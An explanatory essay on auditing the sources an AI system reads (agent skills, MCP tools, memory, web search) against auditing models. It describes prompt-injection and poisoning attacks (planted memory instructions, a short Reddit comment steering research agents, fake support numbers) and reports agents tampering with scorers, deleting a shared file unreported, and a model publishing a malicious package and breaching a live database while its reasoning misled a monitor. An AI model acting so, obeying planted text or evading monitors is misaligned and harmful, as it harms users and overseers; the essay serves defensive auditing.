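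This comparison overstates VirusTotal's accuracy, because ClawHub's review takes the scanners' results into account and no human checked the ratings used here. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious ones, with 4 false alarms. The scanner Snyk Agent Scan caught 28.7%, with 82 false alarms. Scanners based on language models caught more but often flagged harmless skills that install software or request access. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 9,740 skills. Detectors trained on examples wrongly flagged many harmless skills from unfamiliar sources, while existing scanners avoided false alarms largely by missing malicious skills.

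Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different problems. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score, 100, to a skill that copies meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. ClawHub rated the same skill clean because it does this openly and for its stated purpose. A law firm with confidential meeting notes might still refuse it. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists known malware, risky code and requested powers separately. The shop could then reject known malware automatically and have a person decide whether the requested powers fit the job.

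### Tools that change after approval

An approval covers a tool as it was on the day of the audit. Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 registry servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed application can tell a routine move from a takeover. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats, calls a hostile change after approval a "rug pull" and notes that current applications don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

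Updates made without malicious intent can also make agents perform worse. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 515 servers and found that the latest versions had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. When they simulated such updates on 123 servers, GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Added and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference.

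Operators usually address this with version pinning, where they approve one exact version and the software installs only that one. They can also store a hash of the full tool list, including descriptions and parameters, much as Shin recommends for documents. If the hash changes, the application stops using the tool until someone audits it again.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) indicates the workload. Over 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something in their registry record and 3.3% changed their description. If an operator used 20 servers that changed independently at these rates, there would be a 92% chance that at least one record changed in a month and a 49% chance that at least one description did.

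Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its registry description changes, and checking all other servers regularly. In Bharti's data, rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. However, the registry description is at most 100 characters long and can stay the same while the tool descriptions that the model reads change. The operator therefore has to hash the tool list that the server sends.

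A tool pinned to one version can still behave differently later, for example because it fetches data from a remote service. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and 7 changed their responses despite version pins. Their method stores a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs. It later resends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details that always change, such as timestamps.

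Testing 29 random inputs gives a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 10% of all inputs, by the same formula as for sampling documents. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced tools with imitations that behaved differently, which corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks. ProbeID reduced this to 9, while the agent's measured task success stayed the same, so an operator who monitored only task success would have missed the problem.

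Two of the replaced tools always passed because none of the stored inputs made them behave differently from the originals. ProbeID would also miss a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying data elsewhere, so the auditor still needs to monitor network connections in a sandbox. Tools that take actions need a test account, because the audit could otherwise issue real refunds.

### Notes that the system writes for itself

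A system with stored memory adds to its own sources. Suppose the shop's agent reads a forum post claiming that the shop now accepts returns of opened electronics for 30 days, and saves the claim as a note. A month later, the agent finds the note while answering the headphone question. The post may be gone by then, and the shop's documents have been correct throughout.

Companies already try to exploit assistants' stored memory. In a security blog post, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that also instruct an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often assistants followed the instructions.

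*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long one planted text can affect an agent. Agents worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, starting each task with a fresh context but keeping the same memory. The researchers added a malicious instruction to a single tool output in the first task and did not interfere again. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems when all tasks in a series came from one field.

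| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, it affected later tasks in 30% to 71% of runs. In series that mixed the four fields, the text also affected tasks outside its target field in four of the five systems. For example, an instruction about banking might influence a travel booking.

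The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. Letta then had no affected tasks, but Memora still had at least one in 45% of runs. New memories can crowd out a bad one, but an operator can't rely on this.

The source of a stored note also matters. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted memories shifted the answers of ten agents toward the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Notes from tool outputs or other agents did more damage than notes from users. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents treat stored memory as trustworthy and don't check it again.

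### Inspecting, dating and expiring memory

An auditor can see which notes an agent added or rewrote during a task by comparing copies of its memory from before and after, as Yang and colleagues did. Memory systems often summarize what they store, so searching for the original wording isn't enough. Yang's team used an AI judge to recognize rewritten and partial copies.

The auditor also has to check what the system retrieves. In one run with Graphiti, the memory contained the planted text word for word, but the facts returned by the search did not include it. A canary such as the invented lamp's return code can test both storage and retrieval. The auditor has the agent read a page with the code, looks for the code in memory, and then gives the agent unrelated tasks to see whether the code turns up.

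Deleting a false note may not remove the error, because an agent that acts on the note may save a new one about what it did. In the runs in the table, the agent retrieved at least one such later copy in 18% to 40% of the tasks where it retrieved the planted text. Each note should therefore record its source, its date and any earlier notes it draws on, so that someone can find and delete the copies too.

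An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. The shop could let notes from web pages expire after a week and keep a promised extension until the customer's return is complete. The refund period shouldn't be in memory, because the agent can look it up each time. There is still little evidence for such rules. Yang and colleagues leave defenses to future work, and no published test from 2026 appears to measure how much it helps to date notes or let them expire. The closest evidence is Ahmed and colleagues' finding that stating when outdated guidance stopped applying helps large models.

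The forum claim also never expires if the agent rewrites it every few days and each new note is given a new one-week expiry date. A rewritten note therefore has to keep the expiry date of the note it came from, unless someone has checked the claim against the shop's terms of sale.

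## Auditing sources nobody owns: the open web

Suppose the shop connects its chatbot to web search to answer questions the shop's own pages don't cover. A customer whose headphones won't charge asks for the manufacturer's support number. The chatbot searches the web, reads a few pages written by strangers and gives her a number. If the number belongs to a fraudster, the shop can't fix the mistake by correcting its own corpus, because the number came from someone else's page.

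An auditor can check what the shop's chatbot reads on the web by sampling questions and examining the pages they lead to. A corpus audit begins with an inventory of documents and their owners, but the shop can't list the web pages its chatbot might read, and it has no authority over the people who write them. A slightly different question may also bring up different pages. Sampling web pages at random doesn't help, because almost none of them will ever come up in response to a customer's question.

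### Sampling questions instead of documents

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries on 19 topics over 40 days in the spring of 2026. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, appeared for 7,583 of those queries. The researchers' software opened a fresh browser for each query, so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results. It saved each overview, its citations, the first page of ordinary results and the text of most cited pages.

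An auditor could examine the shop's chatbot in a similar way:

1. Draw a random sample of real customer questions that made the chatbot search the web. Add extra questions on risky subjects, such as support numbers and payments, and report their results separately.
2. Ask each question several times in fresh sessions, recording the date, location and model version.
3. For each run, save the search terms, the pages returned, the pages opened, the pages cited and the answer. Copy the text of the pages immediately.
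4. Have one reviewer grade the pages without seeing the answer. Have another check whether each claim in the answer matches the page it cites.
5. Ask the same questions again every month, and add some new ones.

Web pages change, so it matters that an audit copies them immediately. In Xu and colleagues' data, the cited pages appeared to support only 48% of the claims about climate. Most of the climate claims were weather forecasts, and the software had often saved the weather pages hours or days after Google wrote the overview.

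Repeating each query matters because the displayed sources can change between identical requests, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found in an audit of product recommendations. The sources also depended on where on the page the auditor looked. AI Overviews cited an average of 4.9 websites within the text and 5.8 in the panel beside it.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers eight measures for grading sources, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and whether someone is accountable for the page. It applies them to 3,996 sources cited in answers to 100 questions. An AI grader calibrated on human labels closely matched expert judgments, so an auditor needn't read every page.

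The pages cited for one question tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pages. If each question leads to *m* pages and *ρ* is the correlation between the grades of pages from the same question, *n* pages are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose 400 questions lead to eight pages each and *ρ* is 0.2. The 3,200 pages are then worth about 1,333. If 5% of them are unreliable, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.8. Adding questions therefore improves the estimate more than grading extra pages for the same questions.

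### Who chose the page

When the chatbot cites a bad page, the auditor needs to know whether the search engine or the model caused the problem. The model writes the search terms, the engine returns pages, and the model chooses which to use. As with a planted document, the auditor can measure how often the search returns pages of a certain kind, such as forum posts, and how often the model cites them when the search returns them. The first rate depends on the search terms and the engine, and the second on the model and its software.

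An auditor can separate the effects of the search engine, the model and the search terms by changing one at a time. They can send the same search terms to two engines and compare the pages, or give two models the same saved pages and compare the citations. Sending one engine search terms written by two different models shows how much the terms matter.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, recorded what three open-source research agents retrieved and what they cited. These agents run many searches and write a report with citations. All three used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. The share of pages from user-written platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia was nearly the same in retrieval and citation for Co-STORM (16.7% and 16.9%) and STORM (18.7% and 18.6%). For OmniThink, it fell from 23.4% of what the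 agent retrieved to 18.9% of what it cited.

An outside auditor of a commercial system usually sees only the citations. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a complete record of what the system retrieved, because earlier work found differences between the pages a model visits and those it cites. Without that record, the auditor's best option is to compare the citations with the results of an ordinary search for the same question. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited by AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results. Their comparison shows that the two selections differ, but not whether Google's model searched for something else or chose differently from the same pages.

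An auditor can inventory part of what an AI system consults on the open web, because some pages recur across related questions. Zhang and colleagues asked the three research agents 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a cable contract or which antivirus program to buy. Many user-written pages came up repeatedly within a group, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about products. An auditor can list the pages that recur most often, read them in full and check them regularly for changes, although the list would miss pages that appear for only one question.

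### What AI search cites

Whether AI Overviews cite more credible sources than ordinary search returns depends on how far down the page a user would have read. Xu and colleagues rated websites from 0 to 1 with a published credibility score, on which Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The sources the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of search results. Much of that gap comes from social media and similar platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

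The overviews' advantage disappears near the top of the page. When the researchers compared sources within each query, the first ordinary result averaged 0.78 for credibility and the overview's sources 0.74. The first five results were about as credible as the overview's sources. Over the full page, the overviews kept their lead with two of three alternative ratings, but the third showed no significant difference.

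*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical questions and reached a less favorable conclusion. AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results. Ordinary search returned more pages from academic health systems and government health services, while the overviews relied more on commercial health publishers. Both this study and Xu and colleagues' comparison suggest that someone who used to read only the top few results gains little or nothing in source quality.

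Different systems also draw on different parts of the web. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that Grossman and colleagues compared the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists, was below 0.2. Two lists of eight sources with two in common would score 2/14, or 0.14. An audit that finds no problems with one system's sources therefore reveals little about another's. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that similarity between answers and overlap between visible sources are separate measures, so similar answers don't establish that two systems used similar sources.

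Some of the pages that AI search engines cite were written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) asked four of these engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, ran the cited pages through a detection tool and found that all four engines cited AI-generated pages. Detection tools make mistakes, and an AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong. But two pages that a model has rewritten from the same text may look like independent confirmation.

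A good source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. Of these claims, 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the sources disagreed with each other. One overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

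The total of 11% is probably too high, because the software didn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims from overviews with more credible sources were not noticeably better supported. Grading the sources would therefore have missed these errors, which arose when the model summarized the pages.

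### Thirteen words in a forum

Anyone can add a comment to many of the pages that AI search relies on. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured the effect of a single comment. For each agent and group of questions, they picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. Their software then added about 13 words to that page's excerpt in the search results, recommending something that doesn't exist. One addition praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. They changed only what the agents received, so nothing false appeared on the real web.

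| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Report named the invented product, if the text reached the agent | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the text reached the agents, how often they named the invented product depended heavily on the subject. They named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. Longer pages did little to prevent this. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added text was at most 4% of everything they retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the reports that could have used it named the invented product.

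404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which made the study widely known in June 2026, describes the target as the agents behind tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues only counted citations in such products, because attacking them would have meant posting false information on the public web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. The three agents they attacked used a small, older model, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The experiment also assumes that moderators don't remove the comment before a search engine records it. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, Reddit replied that it has fought spam and coordinated manipulation for two decades and now asks suspicious automated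 accounts for verification.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that such attacks were already happening. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. Co-STORM received the planted text 99 times and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

### False support numbers and false shops

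The fraud facing the customer with the broken headphones is already happening. In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which scammers post false support numbers for airlines, travel platforms and banks where AI search will find them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that callers reach a professional-sounding call center that charges far more than the official fees.

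The researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear every day, some of them on government and university websites. Emojis and unusual characters help the phone numbers get past technical filters, but AI systems can still read the numbers. Deleting a post may not end the problem, because archived copies remain available. The figures for brands and posts don't measure how often chatbots give out false numbers. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* documents a separate case in which an AI summary gave Apple Pay users a fraudulent number.

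Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its program for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", since answers vary from one query to the next. Repeated sampling can address this problem. If a false number appears in 5% of answers, a single retry will miss it 95% of the time, but 59 retries have a 95% chance of producing it. If a report gives the number of attempts and the number of false answers, others can test it even if they can't reproduce any one answer.

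*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Small brands were most affected, probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the false ones.

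### Propaganda or a shortage of pages

A dispute about state propaganda centers on a similar shortage. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, which Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes as a Russian propaganda network. About a third of the answers repeated the claims. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence chatbots.

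Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that August. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a note that the claims were disputed. The references came mostly in answers to narrow questions that few reliable pages addressed, a gap researchers call a data void. On this view, the chatbots cite the network because they find little else, and the remedy is to publish better pages.

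The two rates are hard to compare because the questions and chatbots differed. A test built from a network's own false claims will find more of them than one with a broader mix of questions. The explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can create a gap by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered yet, and then fill it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published a hundred reports in nine days. The example shows how quickly someone can fill a gap, but not whether any chatbot used the reports.

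An auditor could test the two explanations by counting how many reliable pages an ordinary search returns for each question. If the network's sites appear only where there are almost no reliable pages, a shortage of such pages explains most of the problem. If the sites also appear where reliable pages are plentiful, the flooding works and operators need to filter sources.

### What each remedy costs

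Operators can limit the search to approved sites, rank reliable sources higher, warn users or refuse to answer. Each choice gives someone power over what counts as reliable.

| Remedy | Cost in coverage | Who decides what is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of approved sites | Loses every site that nobody has reviewed | Whoever writes the list |
| Ranking by reliability | Unrated sites may drop out of sight | Whoever rates the sites and sets the weight of the rating |
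| Warnings | None | Whoever decides which sources to flag, and then the user |
| Refusal when sources are thin | Loses new, local and obscure subjects | Whoever sets the threshold |

The AI Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data cited 7,479 websites, and the 100 most cited accounted for 57% of all citations. An allowlist of those 100 would remove the other 43% of citations but still include YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, where anyone can post.

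Blocking only user-written platforms harms reports less. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, Co-STORM's reports had about two fewer citations each, and their average grade from an AI judge fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that such grades mostly reflect how well the model writes. A grade may therefore hardly change when a report loses the one forum post that explained how to cancel a contract.

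Ranking keeps more of the web, but it needs ratings. The score that Xu and colleagues used covered only 60% of the pages cited by AI Overviews and left out many companies' own sites, such as the National Football League's. The manufacturer's site is the best source for a customer support number, but a ranking that treated unrated sites as unreliable would rank it low. Ratings of whole websites are also easy to exploit. A false number posted on a university's site benefits from the university's reputation, so neither a ranking nor an allowlist that trusts the whole site would stop that part of Dark Sourcery.

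Judging each page separately would avoid this, but it is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text tends to remove the wrong passages, because their planted text was more fluent than genuine comments. They calculated that having a language model check every retrieved page would require 33% to 61% more model calls, or 7% to 11% more if it checked only user-written pages. They didn't measure how many planted comments such a check would catch.

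Warnings preserve coverage and leave the decision to the user. But the chatbots in Podqi's test rarely gave them, and users rarely click on the sources of an AI summary, according to *User First Intelligence*. Adding more citations is no substitute for a warning, because people find an answer with more citations more credible whether or not the citations support it, according to research cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). A warning therefore has to appear in the answer itself and specify what is uncertain, for example that the support number comes from a forum, not the manufacturer.

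Google already withholds many AI Overviews. They appeared for 7.5% of the political queries in Xu and colleagues' sample and 26.6% of the health queries, compared with 13.7% overall. Google says it limits them on sensitive subjects but doesn't publish its criteria. The cited pages supported 94% of the claims in the political overviews, one of the highest rates of any subject, so a low number of overviews is not evidence that they are poorly supported. When no overview appears, users can't tell whether Google found no good sources or considered the subject too sensitive.

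A rule based on thin sources would be easier to explain. The chatbot could refuse to give a number unless two independent pages agree on it, which would stop an attack that relied on a single comment. The rule would do less against Dark Sourcery, where many posts repeat the same false number, because the software would have to detect that the posts aren't independent. It would also stop the chatbot from giving a small brand's number if that number appears only on the brand's own website.

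The shop could set different rules for different questions. For support phone numbers, the chatbot could use only the official sites of manufacturers whose products the shop sells, and decline to give a number it can't find there. For a question about which headphones are comfortable with glasses, other customers' comments may be the best evidence available, and the chatbot can use them if it says where they come from. If the shop stocks forty brands, someone can check their official sites by hand and record who approved each web address and when.

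## Should evaluation effort move from the model to its sources?

Checking the official sites of forty brands takes hours that the shop could also spend comparing language models. Few operators can afford to examine both thoroughly. The argument for putting the hours into sources has five steps:

1. In many deployments, answers depend more on the sources than on which good model the operator picks.
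2. Sources change after someone has tested the model.
3. People can read, correct and delete sources. They can't read a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in the same way.
4. Operators control their sources but seldom the model.
5. The next hour of auditing should therefore go to the sources.

Each of the four factual claims is true of some deployments and false of others. Even where all four are true, the conclusion requires an estimate of how much an hour of each kind of work achieves. And the argument covers only wrong answers, although some AI systems can also take harmful actions.

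### Do sources matter more than the choice of model?

Some of the best evidence for shifting evaluation effort to sources comes from Ghawate's experiment, in which a better search raised the same model's accuracy from 2% to 72%. At Spain's central bank, Llama 70B with good retrieval did about as well as the best cloud model, so time spent choosing between the two would have gained the bank almost nothing.

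But models that perform equally well with good documents can differ greatly when the documents are false or missing. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 mini adopted Lai and Huang's planted answers more than twice as often as o4-mini did. When the search missed the needed passages, Qwen3.5 declined to answer far more often than Apertus. A clean corpus will seldom expose a model to false pages, but it will still lack some of the documents the model needs.

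An operator can check the claim for its own system with four test runs, using two models, each with two versions of the corpus. Suppose model A scores 70% with the old corpus and 85% with a cleaned one, while model B scores 73% and 87%. Cleaning the corpus then adds 14 or 15 points, and switching from model A to model B adds 2 or 3.

The results won't always separate so neatly. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behavior as

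*B* = f(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is everything built around the model, such as prompts, retrieval, memory and tools, and *C* is the setting, including the users and the people who oversee the system. They tested three leading models with four different sets of instructions, for a total of 180 conversations. Instructions to help users verify the answers brought one model to the top score for such help and had no measurable effect on another. It makes no sense to ask what share of the result came from the instructions in general, because the answer depends on the model.

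### How long does an audit stay valid?

Sources change faster than models, so a source audit also goes out of date faster. Suppose a random 2% of a company's 5,000 pages change each week. After about 34 weeks, half of the pages the auditor approved will have changed at least once. The company's tests of a fixed model version would still be valid.

Repeating a source audit takes much less work than doing the first one, which partly answers this objection. If the company keeps a list of page hashes, the auditor has to read only the 100 pages that changed that week.

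Models can also change without notice. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was an online form. A company in that position has to choose another model quickly, and a set of test questions prepared in advance would be very useful.

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues conclude that audits before release need to be followed by continuous monitoring of the products built on a model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* also calls for ongoing audits during deployment. Both papers support more auditing after launch, but the monitoring they propose covers the model's behavior as well as its sources.

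### Can anyone read a model?

Anyone can read a source such as a refund page, but the tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) used one tool that describes this activity in paragraphs of text but sometimes includes invented details, and another that only scores how closely the activity matches single words. Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, although models don't always write down what influences them.

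A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic expects this to make auditing harder as models improve. A stored document doesn't change when an auditor reads it, although a website or remote tool can send an auditor different content than it sends the model.

People can read a corpus, but nobody reads millions of documents, and random samples almost never contain a planted one. Developers can also correct a model without being able to read it. Anthropic continued training a half-finished version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra exercises that rewarded it for respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, its average score for bending evidence to suit its task fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, which was trained without those exercises, scored about 4.1.

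Still, correcting a model is less precise than correcting a page. Anthropic had left the exercises out partly because early evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. The shop can change "30 days" to "14 days" on one page without making the chatbot lazier.

### What can the operator change?

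The shop can edit its refund page this afternoon, but it can't retrain a model it rents. Davis and colleagues point out that companies may be responsible for the failures of systems whose most important component they barely control. If the shop spends an hour finding a flaw in the model, it may therefore only be able to complain to the provider.

The shop can, however, choose a different model, which may be its most consequential decision about the system. It also controls much less of what the chatbot reads once web search is on. It is therefore too simple to say that operators control the sources but not the model.

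The shop needs evidence about the candidate models to choose one, but it doesn't have to produce that evidence itself. If someone else has tested the models and published the results, an employee can read them in an hour. That leaves the question of who should audit the model and how much of the work each operator has to repeat.

### What goes wherever the model goes

According to Davis and colleagues, a few providers supply models that other companies build into millions of systems. If a thorough model audit takes 5,000 hours and 10,000 companies use the model, that works out to half an hour per company. A 40-hour audit of the shop's help pages benefits only the shop.

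Some sources have a similar reach. Thousands of companies may use the same MCP server or agent skill, and a single audit can serve all those that use the audited version. The advantage comes from the number of users, so it also makes sense to audit a popular tool once and publish the result.

Dangerous capabilities are the clearest reason to audit the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a hardened corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An auditor could read every page in the shop's corpus without learning that the model behind the chatbot had this ability.

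Models also differ in how they pursue a task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

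| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models worked through the same scenarios, so an audit of the test's instructions and files would have given the same result for each and couldn't have predicted a difference of 62 percentage points. For a company whose agents can delete files, this is strong evidence against the claim that the choice of model matters little.

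These figures have large uncertainty because they come from only 25 scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios offer opportunities to cheat that may be rare in daily work, so the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't measure how often it would cheat on ordinary tasks. Other tests have found smaller differences between models. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

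One good result is also weak evidence about a model's other weaknesses. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions in outside text, but cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably care more about the Gray Swan result than about the cheating.

The sources available during a model audit can distort its results. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents that solved test tasks by looking up information they weren't supposed to have. In such cases, an agent's score partly measures what it could read during the test. Auditors should therefore also check the documents, tools and network connections in the test.

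### A false statement about the internet

The incidents that Anthropic investigated are a hard case for both sides, because a false source and a badly behaved model each played a part. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skill. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error had left the internet connection open in the test environment, which an outside company had built.

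Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which got online after about 30 actions. It took more than a thousand further actions as part of a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. To get a PyPI account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

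The model's instructions are a context source, so a source audit should have included them. Reading them wouldn't have shown that the statement about the internet was false, because that depended on the actual network. An auditor could have checked it in a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test environment. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. The auditor might also have noticed that the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

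That missing limit mattered especially for Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Better sources had less effect on Mythos 5. The researchers showed each tool output from the incident, without its context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In further replays, the researchers added evidence that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it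 kept acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence.

A blunter statement worked better. When a line in the tool output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in its task stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. An auditor could therefore confirm that the right rule is in the context and still overestimate its effect.

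Anthropic's model audits before release found no sign of misbehavior this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built one after the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. A model audit can therefore measure this tendency, but only after someone has thought of the right situation to test. The new test also has a weakness, because its environment really is simulated and the models took severely harmful actions only when they treated some part of it as fake.

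The most direct safeguard would have been to rehearse the complete test. An auditor who ran the model in the finished environment and recorded its network connections would have seen it reach the internet more than 1,300 actions before it published the package. Reading the model's explanations would have been less useful. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

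| What went wrong | Source audit | Model audit | System audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions wrongly denied internet access | Finds it by testing the connection | Misses it | Finds it by recording connections |
| The instructions set no limits on targets | Finds it by reading them | Misses it | Finds it if the model attacks an outside system |
| The model discounted signs that systems were real | Misses it | Finds it only with a test that mixes both kinds of sign | Finds it if the rehearsal produces such signs |
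| The model's reasoning misled a monitor | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the auditor tests the monitor too |

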